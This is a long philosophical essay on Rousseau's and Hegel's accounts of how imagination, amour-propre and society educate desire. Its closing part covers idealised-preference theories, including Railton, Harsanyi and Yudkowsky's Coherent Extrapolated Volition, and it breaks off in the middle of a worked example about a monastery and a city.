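Rousseau calls a being strong when its strength exceeds its needs and weak when its needs exceed its strength, so an insect may be strong and an elephant weak. He never tries to measure powers and wants on a single scale, but suppose we could. Nora has powers of 10 and wants of 8, a surplus of 2. She learns a trade, earns more and travels, and her powers rise to 14. While travelling, she also sees how other people live, and her wants rise to 20. She now has a shortfall of 6, so in Rousseau's sense she is weaker,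 even though she can do more than before.

In this example each added unit of power came with three added units of want. If each unit of power $p$ brings $k$ units of want $w$, the balance changes by

$$\Delta (p - w) = (1 - k)\,\Delta p.$$

New powers therefore improve the balance when $k$ is below 1 and worsen it when $k$ is above 1. Rousseau's gloom about progress amounts to a claim that $k$ is usually above 1 once imagination is awake. He doesn't conclude that people should want as little as possible. Nora's original surplus of 2 would leave some of her powers idle, and he prefers a balance in which she uses them all. (In a growing child he welcomes the surplus, which the child can spend on learning to think.)

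Satisfying desires may not close the gap either. Rousseau says that the surest way to make a child miserable is to give him everything he wants. He'll ask for the cane in your hand, then your watch, then the bird flying past, then a star. Eventually you will have to refuse him, and the refusal will hurt him more than going without would have. Giving the child what he wants makes him want more, as the phone reviews from Ruth's assistant did for her.

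But counting only the shortfall ignores the wants Nora can satisfy. With powers of 14, she may satisfy more wants than she originally had, and a person might reasonably accept some frustration in exchange. Rousseau's best reply is his argument about conveniences. If habit wears away the pleasure of having a thing and leaves only the pain of losing it, then satisfying these wants adds little to Nora's life. That is plausible for a faster phone but much less so for medicine. In the same book, Rousseau tells his readers to get rid of their doctors and observes that scarcely half of all children live to adolescence. Parents who learn that a cure exists but can't yet afford it have gained a painful new want. Few of them would wish they had never heard of the cure, and if their child recovers, the pleasure is unlikely to wear off.

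### What else imagination makes possible

In the fourth book of *Emile*, Rousseau argues that pity depends on imagination, so he did not think people would be better off without imagination. Emile can't feel for someone who is suffering until he imagines himself in that person's place. Rousseau says people pity only the misfortunes they think could happen to them, which is why kings have no pity for their subjects and the rich are hard on the poor. The tutor teaches Emile how easily fortunes change, so that he can imagine himself poor.

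This is hard to reconcile with the *Discourse*, where Rousseau says that pity comes before all reflection, notes that horses dislike treading on a living body, and describes a solitary person who feels pity at full strength though his imagination pictures nothing. Rousseau may have changed his mind, or he may have meant two different responses: flinching at pain one can see, which an animal can do, and caring about someone whose pain one has to picture. If he meant two responses, the same imagination that lets Ruth envy her friend's phone also lets her worry about the people who mined the metals in it.

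Imagination also gives pleasure directly. The heroine of Rousseau's novel *Julie* (1761), a contented wife and mother, writes to her former lover that people enjoy what they obtain less than what they hope for, and she pities anyone who has nothing left to desire. She is a restless fictional character, but her remark is hard to reconcile with *Emile*'s ideal of a perfect balance between wants and powers. If hoping is itself enjoyable, a gap between the two is partly good. Ruth might enjoy the week before the phone arrives more than the month after, and a record of which wants the assistant satisfied would leave out her pleasure in looking forward to it.

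### Whether *amour-propre* can learn to accept equality

On a pessimistic reading, Rousseau regards *amour-propre* as a disease of social life that people can at best contain. His note on it in the *Discourse* supports this reading. He calls the passion artificial, says it inclines each person to think more highly of himself than of anyone else, and blames it for all the evils people do to one another. Johnston translates it as "vain self-love", which makes the term itself disapproving.

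N. J. H. Dent, in *Rousseau* (1988), and Frederick Neuhouser, in *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), argue that this describes *amour-propre* gone wrong. On their reading, people basically want to count for something in the eyes of others, and a person can do so without counting for more than everyone else. Ruth and Nora could not both be preferred, as each demanded, but they can regard each other as equals, and then both have what they need. The desire is still comparative, because being someone's equal is a relation to that person, but everyone can now satisfy it. This is close to the mutual recognition that Hegel later described.

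Rousseau's texts also support this view. In the *Discourse*, he says that once people have the idea of respect, everyone claims a right to it, and a right that everyone claims is at least something everyone could have. He adds that the passion for distinction produces both the best and the worst in us, though he thinks it produces far more bad than good. In *Emile*, he says that *amour-propre* becomes a virtue when we extend it to other people, but also that when Emile first compares himself with others, he will want to come first.

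Dent and Neuhouser's reading seems to fit Rousseau's work as a whole better. If *amour-propre* could only demand superiority, Rousseau would be seeking something he thought impossible in *Emile* and *The Social Contract*. The *Discourse* taken alone fits the pessimistic reading better, because it mostly describes societies in which wealth and dependence have already made people rivals. The difference between the books suggests that the form *amour-propre* takes depends on social conditions. Accordingly, Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another or so poor that he has to sell himself.

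However, equal respect doesn't end every comparison. Nora may have all the respect due to a person and still want people to admire her playing, and people usually admire those who do something better than most. Equality can make it possible for someone to play badly and miss out on a compliment without losing her place among her friends.

This difference affects what would satisfy Ruth. If she only wants her friends not to look down on her, a cheap phone might be enough, or a change in how they judge people. If she wants a better phone than theirs, she can be satisfied only if someone else is disappointed. Either desire could lead her to buy the same phone, and taking her preference as given means serving both desires in the same way.

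### The tutor who arranges what the boy wants

Emile's education is meant to shape *amour-propre* before it can do damage. Rousseau says that every child has three kinds of teacher: nature, other people, and things. Adults control only the lessons that come from people, and only partly, since nobody can direct everything the people around a child say and do. In the second book he recommends that a young child depend on things and never on anyone's will. A child who hears that there are no more biscuits accepts it, unless he thinks it's a lie. If an adult has biscuits but refuses to share them, the child finds a will he can fight or flatter, and so begins to care about mastery.

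The tutor therefore hides his will by arranging circumstances instead of giving orders. Emile gets short notes inviting him to a dinner or a boat trip, and sometimes can't find anyone to read them to him until it's too late, so he soon wants to learn to read. Rousseau claims to have used a similar method on a spoiled boy who threatened to go out by himself when refused a walk. Rousseau wished him a pleasant journey, and a footman, as instructed, declined to go with him. The boy went out alone into a scene that Rousseau had arranged with the father's consent.

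Rousseau says openly that the pupil should always believe he is the master while the tutor really is, because no subjection is as complete as one that looks like freedom. Emile should do only what he wants, but the tutor should determine what he wants. Rousseau adds that a boy whom nobody thwarts has nothing to hide, so the tutor can study him as he really is. But someone recording Emile's choices would find them sincere, consistent and free of visible pressure, and could easily miss that another person had planned them.

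Readers have disagreed sharply about this. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lester Crocker thought that Rousseau's doctrines, taken seriously, point towards totalitarianism and the manipulation of consciences. Schaeffer, in *Rousseau on Education, Freedom, and Judgment*, traces the stages of Emile's education in judgment, which also trains readers by confronting them with hard alternatives. If she is right, the tutor's control is meant to produce someone who can eventually do without it.

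The later parts of *Emile* give evidence for both views. When Emile reaches manhood, the tutor tells him what he has done and why, which a manipulator would normally avoid. Emile then asks the tutor to keep guiding him. On the last page, married and expecting a child, Emile says he will bring up the child himself but will need the tutor as long as he lives. It is doubtful that his freedom from the crowd's opinion extends to the tutor's.

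Emile's approval can't settle the matter, because the tutor formed the judgment behind it. This alone doesn't condemn the tutor, since the same is true of anyone who grows up grateful to their parents. The more serious objection is that he allows so few other influences. Hayek's defence of advertisers relied on competition among influences, whereas the tutor's method depends on keeping other influences away. Rousseau had a reason for this, since he thought ordinary society would teach Emile vanity and envy instead, but it leaves Emile little to compare with the wants he has been given.

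### Natural man as a baseline

If society has distorted what people want, one might hope to remove the distortion and serve the preferences that remain. Some of Rousseau's images support this hope. In the *Discourse*, he compares the human soul to a statue of the sea god Glaucus, which time and storms have so disfigured that it looks like a wild beast. In *Emile*, he defines nature as our dispositions before opinion corrupts them, and compares them to a plant forced to grow sideways. When freed, the plant keeps its bend, but its new growth turns upward again.

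Rousseau didn't think anyone could fully separate natural man from what society had added, though. In the preface to the *Discourse*, he describes the state of nature as one that no longer exists, perhaps never did and probably never will, although we need accurate ideas about it to judge our present state. He asks what experiments would reveal natural man from inside society, and leaves the question to the greatest philosophers and the most powerful kings. Removing influences one at a time wouldn't be enough. If a designer withheld the assistant's suggestions from some users, those users would still be influenced by friends, schools and billboards. Removing all deliberate guidance wouldn't work either. Rousseau writes in the opening pages of *Emile* that someone left to himself among other people from birth would be the most disfigured of all, like a shrub that has sprung up in the middle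 of a path.

Natural man, even if somebody could recover him, would want food, a mate and a place to sleep. He would have no view on phones, music or the government, and he wouldn't care for one friend more than another. Serving only the desires Ruth shares with him would leave out almost everything she cares about. Rousseau himself rejected going back to live in the forests with the bears, and said that people like him could no longer live on grass and acorns or do without laws. Even his favourite period, the time of the huts and the dancing, came after people had begun to want admiration.

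The idea of natural man is more useful for asking about one desire at a time. For example, Ruth can ask whether she would still want the new phone if nobody ever saw her use it. She may be able to answer that, and if the answer is no, she has learned that the desire depends on an audience. This doesn't show that she should give it up, since her wish to make her friends laugh also depends on an audience.

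Rousseau aimed to make a new kind of man. He calls Emile a savage made to live in cities, and Saiz, in *La educación rousseauniana como liberación y esclavitud*, reads this education as constructing a man who differs from the primitive savage but keeps his essential qualities. Someone has to decide which qualities are essential, and Rousseau wants to keep the savage's independence from other people's opinions but not his indifference to particular people. The choice is attractive, but both qualities are natural to the savage, so naturalness can't be the reason for keeping one and dropping the other.

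## Hegel on how society educates desire

Rousseau had asked what society added to natural desire, but Hegel asked what makes a desire a person's own. In the introduction to his *Philosophy of Right*, he argues that people simply find their first desires in themselves, much as they find that they are tall or short. He did not think that being natural gave a desire any authority, and he held that it becomes a person's own only when she has done something with it. A child has the capacity for freedom but isn't yet free, and becomes free by working on herself.

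### Three forms of will

In its simplest form, the will follows the impulses it happens to have. For example, Nora leaves work on a freezing evening and wants to be warm. A dog with the same desire will go to the nearest fire unless something stops it, but Hegel says a human being can step back from an impulse and decide whether to act on it. Nora also has to decide how to get warm, because her desire doesn't specify a coat, a bus or a bowl of soup.

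Once Nora steps back, she can choose. In a shop with three coats she can take any of them, or none, or return one the next day. Hegel says this is what people usually mean by freedom, but he thinks it is only part of it. His English translator calls it "caprice", although the German word, *Willkür*, covers careful choices as well as whims. Nora is free to pick, but she didn't produce the options or the inclinations she uses to compare them. Hegel says the determinists were right to insist on this, and that anyone who takes such choosing for freedom is under a delusion. Exchanging the coat doesn't help, because she didn't produce her next inclination either.

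Nora's inclinations also conflict. She wants the warm coat, the red coat and the money, and she can't tell from the wants themselves how much weight to give each. She might work out which choice will bring her the most satisfaction, which is roughly what an economist means by maximising utility. Hegel counts this as an achievement of *Bildung*, because someone who thinks about her happiness as a whole no longer just acts on the impulse of the moment. But what makes her happy still depends on what she happens to enjoy, so her calculation is based on the same impulses it was meant to judge.

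For Hegel, the will is fully free when its aims come from its own freedom, and he calls this "the free will which wills the free will." He spends the rest of the book giving this formula content, arguing that free people have reason to want property, morality, family and the state because freedom becomes real in them. His everyday example is friendship. If Nora gives up a Saturday to help Ruth move house, she limits herself, but the limit doesn't feel foreign to her because she sees being Ruth's friend as part of who she is. She still has her natural liking for company, and it is now part of a friendship she could defend.

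For Hegel, a will is free in this last sense only if the person approves of their aims and reason supports them. Approval alone isn't enough, because a swindler may approve of swindling after long thought. Hegel compares the rational to a highway on which everyone travels.

The same coat could satisfy Nora's desire in any of these forms. She might grab it because she is cold, prefer it to two others, or want it as part of a life in which she keeps a job and sees her friends in January, and the shop would record the same sale in each case.

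### From desire to recognition

Hegel had already argued in his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), also translated as *The Phenomenology of Mind*, that nobody can become a free self alone. His argument follows someone trying to be certain that she is an independent self, and each attempt fails for a reason that leads to the next attempt. Like Rousseau's story of the forest, it isn't meant as history.

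For Hegel, a person first desires things. By eating an apple, she proves that it counts for nothing against her. But the proof disappears with the apple, and when she gets hungry again she has to find another. In Peter Singer's summary, which appears in First Things' *Hegel on desire*, self-consciousness needs an outside object but also finds itself limited by it, so if it does away with the object, it destroys what it needed. Someone who buys one coat after another is in much the same position, although a coat lasts longer than an apple.

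Nora therefore needs something that can confirm her independence and still exist afterwards. Only another person can do that, because only another person can freely acknowledge her. Brandom, in *The structure of desire and recognition*, describes a move from biological desire, with its wants and their fulfilment, to a social relation that exists only when it is mutual. Nora can eat an apple on her own, but she needs Ruth to give her recognition, and it will mean little to her unless she regards Ruth as someone whose judgment matters.

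At first, though, each person wants to receive acknowledgement without giving any. Hegel imagines a fight to the death, in which both sides risk their lives to show that they value something more than staying alive. Brandom treats this risk as central because, on his reading, people make themselves who they are partly through what they will sacrifice. But a winner who kills his opponent loses the only person who could have acknowledged him.

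If one fighter gives in to save his life, he becomes a servant and the other becomes his master. The servant works on things for the master to enjoy and acknowledges him as superior. But the acknowledgement is worthless, because the master wanted it from an independent person and has made the servant dependent. If Nora could sack anyone who disliked her coat, she would learn nothing from her colleagues' compliments. Rousseau had argued that the demand to come first fails because other people make the same demand and won't give way. In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, the demand fails even when one of them does give way.

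The servant does better than the master. Suppose the servant makes the master's coats. He may be cold himself, but he has to put off his own wants while he cuts and sews, which is why Hegel calls labour "desire restrained and checked." Unlike the master, who uses things up, the servant gives them a shape that lasts. He can see his own skill and judgment in the finished coat, and he discovers that he has a mind of his own. By then he probably also wants the seams to be straight, a desire he didn't have when he started.

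According to *The Phenomenology of Mind*, work has this effect only on someone who has feared for his whole existence. Without that fear, the servant would gain only stubbornness and limited cleverness. This is the least convincing step in the argument. Apprentices have long learned to care about their work without first fearing for their lives, and when Hegel describes education through work in the *Philosophy of Right*, he leaves the fear out. There, workers acquire the habit of keeping busy and learn to adapt what they do to the material and to other people. Unlike clumsy workers, they also learn to make what they intended.

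None of this makes servitude acceptable. The servant has gained a sense of himself, but the master still doesn't recognize him. In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (trans. H. B. Nisbet, 1991), Hegel grants that a person in chains can withdraw into himself and be free there, but he adds that a person exists for others in his body, so violence to his body is violence to him.

### How needs multiply

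In a market, people depend on one another without being masters and servants. The *Philosophy of Right* describes a system of needs in which each person meets her own needs by working to meet other people's. Some of the book's liveliest remarks come from the "additions", which an editor compiled from students' lecture notes, so they may not be Hegel's exact words.

An animal has limited needs and limited ways of meeting them. People can extend both, partly by dividing a need into more specific ones. Nora's distant ancestors needed to cover themselves, but she needs clothes for rain, work, funerals and running. The means of meeting each need then become needs themselves. Once Nora has a raincoat, for example, she needs waterproofing spray and a hook in the hall. Hegel says this process goes on without end.

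Dividing needs in this way takes thought, and thought brings in standards of taste and usefulness. Eventually, according to one of the additions, "it is no longer need but opinion which has to be satisfied." Nora's old coat keeps out the cold as well as it ever did, but people now think its cut looks dated.

Some of this opinion comes from people with something to sell. Hegel told his students that what the English call "comfort" has no limit, because somebody can always show you that what you took for comfort is really discomfort. The need for more of it doesn't quite arise in you, he said, but comes from people who hope to profit by creating it. (Galbraith made a similar charge against advertisers more than a century later.)

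Other people also multiply Nora's needs, even when they don't hope to profit. She gets her clothes from other people, so she has to accept some of their views about clothes. Hegel thinks it wise to follow convention in dress and mealtimes, since showing off one's own judgment about them isn't worth the trouble. But he thinks people want to be the equals of others, which makes them copy, and also want to assert themselves by being distinctive. Suppose two of ten colleagues start wearing long coats to stand out. Over the winter, six of the others buy long coats so as not to look out of place. The original two no longer stand out, so they buy short ones. Eight people have now bought ten coats, though none of them needed a new coat to keep warm.

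Stigler and Becker would attribute this to a constant taste for distinction. Hegel's account also includes a wish for equality, so someone who copies her friends may not be trying to outdo them.

He also suggests, in another addition, that having many needs makes each one less pressing. Rousseau had compared a person's wants with her powers, and that comparison changes if wants can differ in strength. Suppose Nora has $n$ wants of average strength $s$, and their total pull on her is

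$$W = n s.$$

If she goes from 10 wants of strength 1 to 20 wants of strength 0.4, their total strength falls from 10 to 8. If their strength falls only to 0.8, the total rises to 16. Doubling her wants therefore calms her only if their average strength falls by more than half, and Hegel offers no evidence that it does. His suggestion is plausible for coats, since someone who owns five can easily do without a sixth. It is less plausible for standing among colleagues, because someone with more ways to lose it may well worry about it more.

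### Needs that come from ideas

For Hegel, social needs combine a natural part with a part that comes from ideas, and the second outweighs the first. He calls such an idea a *Vorstellung*, which translators also render as "representation". The *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences* (1830) places it between perception and thought. A person has a *Vorstellung* of something when she can hold it in mind without needing to perceive it, though she may not yet grasp what it essentially is.

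Suppose Nora sees a friend in a long grey coat. That evening she can still picture it, with less detail and freshness, but without depending on the street where she saw it. At first, such pictures come back only when something similar prompts them. In the *Encyclopaedia*'s account, imagination starts when she can call them up as she likes. It then connects them, and one of the lecture additions notes that the image of an object may bring to mind the people who own it or with whom we have discussed it. When Nora pictures the coat, she also pictures her friend's ease at parties. By connecting images, she also forms general ideas, such as the idea of being well dressed.

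At its most creative, imagination gives a general idea a form that people can see or hear, as a symbol or a sign. A symbol has something in common with what it stands for, as a lion does with courage, but a sign need not. Hegel's examples of signs include the cockade, a rosette that people wore on their hats to show political allegiance. Its colours don't resemble the cause they stand for. Words are signs too, and because people can understand them without picturing anything, they help the mind move from imagination to thought.

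Hegel wrote these paragraphs about knowledge, but they also help to explain how someone can need a coat for reasons other than staying warm or dry. If a certain coat shows that its wearer belongs to a profession, a newcomer to that profession needs one. She can't meet the need by privately deciding that her old anorak means the same thing, because a sign works only if other people read it the same way.

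Hegel agrees with Rousseau that imagination removes the limits on desire. He says people's ideas carry their desires beyond the closed circle of animal instinct. But while Rousseau's tutor tries to keep a boy's imagination inactive for as long as he can, Hegel treats imagination as a stage on the way to thinking. To want a coat she can't see, Nora has to hold it in mind. Considering a want without acting on it takes the same ability.

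This is partly why Hegel calls the dominance of such needs a liberation. Cold affects Nora whatever anybody thinks about it, but a dress code is a necessity that people have made themselves. In dealing with it they are dealing with human opinion, and they can argue about the code and change it.

### The reply to Rousseau

In a remark on this liberation, Hegel rejects the view that people were free in a state of nature because they needed little and could take it directly from their surroundings. He argues that a person with only bodily needs would be sunk in nature. Hunger and cold would determine everything she did, and she would have no other aim by which to judge them. Freedom begins when she can distinguish herself from her needs and reflect on them. He adds that this view also overlooks the freedom people gain by working.

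In an earlier remark, Hegel discusses the belief that uncivilised people are innocent and that education corrupts them. He thinks people who believe this treat education as something external, as if it spoiled a person who was already complete. He describes education as a hard struggle against the immediacy of desire and the caprice of inclination, and says that people dislike it partly because it is hard. To illustrate what they gain from it, he describes an uneducated man, who often hurts his neighbours' feelings without intending to because he doesn't consider how they will take what he does. Somebody who wears running clothes to a funeral may likewise cause pain without meaning any disrespect. If she learns what clothes mean to the people around her, she gains control over what her actions express.

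In the same remark, Hegel criticises people who make the opposite mistake of treating comfort and pleasure as final ends and education as a means to them. Stigler and Becker's theory comes close to this view, since it treats training as an input that a person uses to produce enjoyment. Hegel thinks education also changes what the person is trying to achieve.

Hegel doesn't name Rousseau in either remark, and the view he criticizes matches only part of what Rousseau wrote. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that civil society turned a stupid and limited animal into an intelligent being and a man. The remaining dispute is whether a person living in society can use natural simplicity as a standard. Hegel argues that Athenian luxury produced Diogenes' whole way of life by determining what he protested against, even though the Greek philosopher scorned possessions and seemed to have escaped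 Athenian society. Rousseau relates in his *Confessions* that he gave up gold trimmings and white stockings in the 1750s and sold his watch. Giving up the stockings would have been an ordinary change of clothes if his society hadn't treated them as a sign of rank.

### Dependence on opinion

Rousseau's main complaint, however, was that people come to live by the opinion of others, not that their needs are artificial. Hegel answers that someone with social needs is concerned with her own opinion, which is also everyone's. But the opinion belongs to Nora's colleagues as a group, and she may have had no say in it. Like a tyrant's orders, a dress code can be a human creation without being hers.

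Hegel has a better answer in his discussion of the corporation, a guild-like body that trains people, admits them to a trade and protects them if they fall on hard times. Hegel writes that a businessman who belongs to no such body has no settled standing, so he has to win recognition by displaying his success, and "to these proofs no limits can be set." A member needs no other proof than his membership. For example, if Nora works as a tailor on her own, she may have to wear an expensive coat so that customers think business is good, and her rivals then have to wear better ones. If a respected guild vouches for her work, she doesn't need the expensive coat.

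Hegel accepts much of Rousseau's diagnosis. He agrees that people depend on opinion without limit when appearances are the only evidence of their worth. But he wants them to depend on better-informed opinion rather than become independent of it. The opinion should come from others who know the work and whose own work they respect, which is close to mutual recognition. This helps a corporation's members but not day labourers, whom Hegel expressly distinguishes from them. His claim that riches within a corporation cease to inspire pride or envy also seems too hopeful.

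Scholars disagree about whether markets can make economic conduct social without corporations. Allen Wood, in *Hegel's Ethical Thought* (1990), thinks that economic conduct becomes properly social only in corporations. *Hegel's System of Needs* (1998) argues that market relations can already make the pursuit of private ends both social and free of natural compulsion. Hegel's text gives support to each view. He says that self-seeking in a market helps meet everyone's needs, but also that an isolated person's business is mere self-seeking. These statements are compatible if people can contribute to others' needs without intending to. Nora's sewing keeps her customers warm even if she cares only about the money. Hegel says that this unconscious cooperation isn't enough, and that in a corporation people come to know about it and will it.

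### Where the education breaks down

Hegel acknowledged the market's limits. He says that satisfying desires breeds new ones without end, and that civil society produces extravagance and want, in which both rich and poor degenerate. He calls the liberation from natural need "abstract" because people's aims remain private. Learning to dress for an office frees Nora from thinking only about the cold, but it doesn't give her an aim she can endorse. The market reliably takes people from the first form of will, following impulses, to the second, choosing among them, and gives them far more to choose from, but it doesn't by itself take them to the third.

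Work doesn't always educate. Hegel had read the economists of his time, including Adam Smith, and he saw that dividing up a job makes each worker's part simpler and more mechanical, until a machine can take over. The servant who made a whole coat could recognise his own judgment in it, but someone who sews buttonholes all day will find much less of her own in the result. Hegel says the class tied to such work becomes dependent and distressed, and can't enjoy the wider freedoms and intellectual benefits of society.

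Poverty is the most serious problem for Hegel's account. Poor people keep the needs that society has taught them, he writes, but lose most of its advantages, including health care, the chance to learn a skill and the protection of the courts. The level at which someone counts as poor also depends on the society. Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a day labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Hegel thinks that people who fall below the level that membership of their society requires can lose their self-respect and turn against that society. He says that nobody can claim a right against nature, but that once society exists, poverty becomes a wrong that one class does to another. The fact that society created a need is therefore no excuse for leaving people unable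 to meet it.

Hegel considers two remedies for poverty and rejects both. If the rich or public institutions support the poor directly, the poor live without working, which offends their self-respect. If the authorities give them work, the extra goods add to a surplus that already lacks buyers. He concludes that civil society, for all its wealth, isn't rich enough to prevent poverty. His argument is weaker than he supposed, because poor people with more money would buy some of the surplus. Public work also needn't produce goods for sale, as Hegel's own examples of street lighting and bridges show. The objection about self-respect is harder to dismiss, but it depends partly on what a society teaches people to be ashamed of.

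### Does Hegel approve of whatever a society teaches?

If people become free through the education their society gives them, it seems a society could make anyone free by training her to want her place in it. Hegel leaves himself open to this objection. He says that someone who wills the rational doesn't act as a particular individual, and that educated people can do what others do without asserting their peculiarities. He also writes, in the preface to the *Philosophy of Right*, that what is rational is actual and what is actual is rational. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), accused him of putting philosophy at the service of the Prussian state.

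A maid in a town with a sumptuary law, which sets what people of each rank may wear, might grow up thinking silk would be wrong for someone like her. She would obey without effort, offend nobody and never want a silk dress. According to the objection, Hegel has to count her desires as educated and therefore free.

Hegel's introduction gives him grounds to deny it. He insists there that explaining how an institution arose doesn't justify the institution. A Roman law allowed creditors to cut up a debtor and share out the pieces, and he ridicules a jurist who defended it on the ground that it made credit more secure. He also describes a will sunk in its object and guided by an outside authority, which he finds in children, in slaves and in superstition. He says that anything I am to recognize has to become mine and prove valid to me. The fact that obedience comes easily to the maid isn't enough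 to meet this condition.

Hegel thinks individuals should have the final say over their occupation. In the ideal city of Plato's *Republic*, rulers assign people to their class, and in a caste system, birth determines it. Hegel objects that both leave out the individual's own choice. A society could train everyone to be content with an assigned place and still deny them the choice he requires.

Frederick Neuhouser develops this answer in *Foundations of Hegel's Social Theory* (2000). He reads Hegel as holding that good institutions must secure the conditions people need to be free, and that their members must also be able to reflect on them and endorse them for good reasons. Axel Honneth defends a related view in *Freedom's Right* (2011), and adds that people can criticise an institution by the standard of freedom it already claims to serve. The maid might ask what the law is for. If it exists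 to keep people of higher rank recognisable, she has no reason, as their equal, to accept it, whatever she was brought up to feel.

This reading fits the introduction to the *Philosophy of Right* much better than Popper's does. But the maid has to reflect with a mind that the same town has formed. Rousseau's Emile also approved of his education when his tutor finally explained it. Her position is somewhat better than Emile's because no single person planned her upbringing in secret, the law is public, and she can compare what her employer, her priest and her friends say about it. Whether that is enough depends on how much these people differ and whether she can disagree with them without losing her job.

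Hegel's own judgment shows how hard the test is to apply. The *Philosophy of Right* says that a woman's proper vocation is in the family and a man's is in the state, learning and work. He evidently believed reason supported this arrangement. Most of his readers now think reflection counts against it, and their reflection draws on an education that very few women of his time could get.

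## Aiming at what people would want on reflection

If reflection under better conditions can correct a view like Hegel's about women, one could aim directly at people's idealised preferences. An idealised preference is what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. It could stay the same while her everyday wants change. Ruth may want the new phone on Monday and not on Thursday, but with better information she might prefer the old one on both days.

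### From better information to growing up together

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He wanted social policy to serve true preferences, except antisocial ones, such as those rooted in sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He evidently didn't expect information alone to remove these.

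The philosopher Peter Railton defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he saw his situation with full and vivid knowledge and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Shemmer, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, 2011). Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. The doubled "want" matters because the informed self is in effect advising the actual one. An all-knowing Lonnie has no use for a doctor's opinion, but he would want the actual Lonnie to get one.

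In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea to all of humanity, as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where these wishes agree and leave options open where it can't predict what people would decide.

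Yudkowsky added the last condition because he didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. People change through contact with other people, so the system has to model that contact too. What Nora would want on reflection then depends on who she argues with and which of them she comes to admire. Social influence is therefore part of how the target is defined, even if the system has perfect data on what Nora wants now.

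Yudkowsky didn't want the extrapolation to include every social influence, and thought it might leave out some, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. It therefore needs a way to distinguish influences that educate people from those that merely capture their attention. Yudkowsky leaves this to people's extrapolated wishes about how those wishes should be extrapolated, but the system needs a rule for extrapolating before it can work them out. He accepts that programmers would have to supply a first version, which the extrapolated volition could later rewrite.

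### Criticism from a person's own standpoint

The appeal of these theories is clearest when a desire rests on a mistake. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to drink from a glass until he learns that it contains poison, and wanting to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case, the later desire seems better than the earlier one, not merely different. These theories explain why, and they also explain regret. Fred would be disappointed by box A because he wanted a diamond all along and the box doesn't contain one.

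The distinction between basic and derived preferences is enough to explain these cases. Fred's basic want never changes, and a new fact corrects his choice of means. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but actually because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. He really does want Steve dead, so the murder isn't a poor means to something else he wants. But his own convictions still give grounds for criticising the desire.

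Abba Lerner resented the teacher who told him that he didn't want what he said he wanted. An idealising theory gives the teacher less authority than she claimed, because she would have to show that Lerner himself would give up the want if he understood it better. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to her. Under such a theory, even a want that everyone shares can be mistaken. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky wanted a system that could discover which present practices would horrify us later, without its programmers having to know the answer.

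A claim to know someone's deeper wishes is still easy to abuse. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend, Fred, should stop extrapolating his wishes at the point where he would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should defer to him. Yudkowsky didn't apply the same limit to a superhuman AI, but he thought such an AI should need much stronger grounds for steering people towards something they can't yet understand than for warning them against something they would regret. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise suggest that the right target depends on how much a system can affect. An assistant that can affect only one user might reasonably follow that user's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims.

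### Can one adviser understand every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how anyone could compare the secular and religious lives she might lead, when each would make her a different person with different loves and hates. Railton's adviser would need to understand each life as the person living it would.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the theory unworkable. Suppose the adviser lives each life in turn and remembers the earlier ones. After thirty years in a city, she can't experience a monastery as someone who has never known anything else would. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she has verdicts from people who cared about different things and still needs a way to weigh them. Sobel also suspects that we can value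 things as we do partly because of our human limits. Murphy (1999) compares this with an objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles without knowing who they are. Critics objected that people so detached from any particular life would have too little basis for choosing.

Rosati similarly objects that an adviser who could appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness would have to change so completely that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that the adviser's advice would have authority. An adviser who feels what Ruth's friends feel might tell Ruth to stop pointing out their faults. But if Ruth lacks that empathy, she may care no more about this advice than a person who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of herself would order.

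Norlin (1995) replies in a review of Rosati's article that she shows only that such an adviser would be puzzling, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't apply to theories that give the adviser only the information a person is capable of having. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the objection about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. For example, if Ruth wishes she were more considerate, the empathetic adviser is not alien to her.

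These replies work well for ordinary decisions. An adviser needn't rank every possible life to tell Lonnie not to drink the milk. Norlin's more modest adviser is also easier to imagine, but what a person can understand depends partly on what has already happened to her.

### The monastery and the city

Tom is twenty-five and likes solitude and company about equally. He plans to spend a year in a monastery and a year in a large city, and then decide how to live. Let $w$ be the weight he gives to solitude, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to company. He starts at 0.5. Suppose that a year in the monastery moves him halfway towards 1, and a year in the city moves him halfway towards 0:

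$$M(w) = \frac{1+w}{2}, \qquad C(w) = \frac{w}{2}.$$

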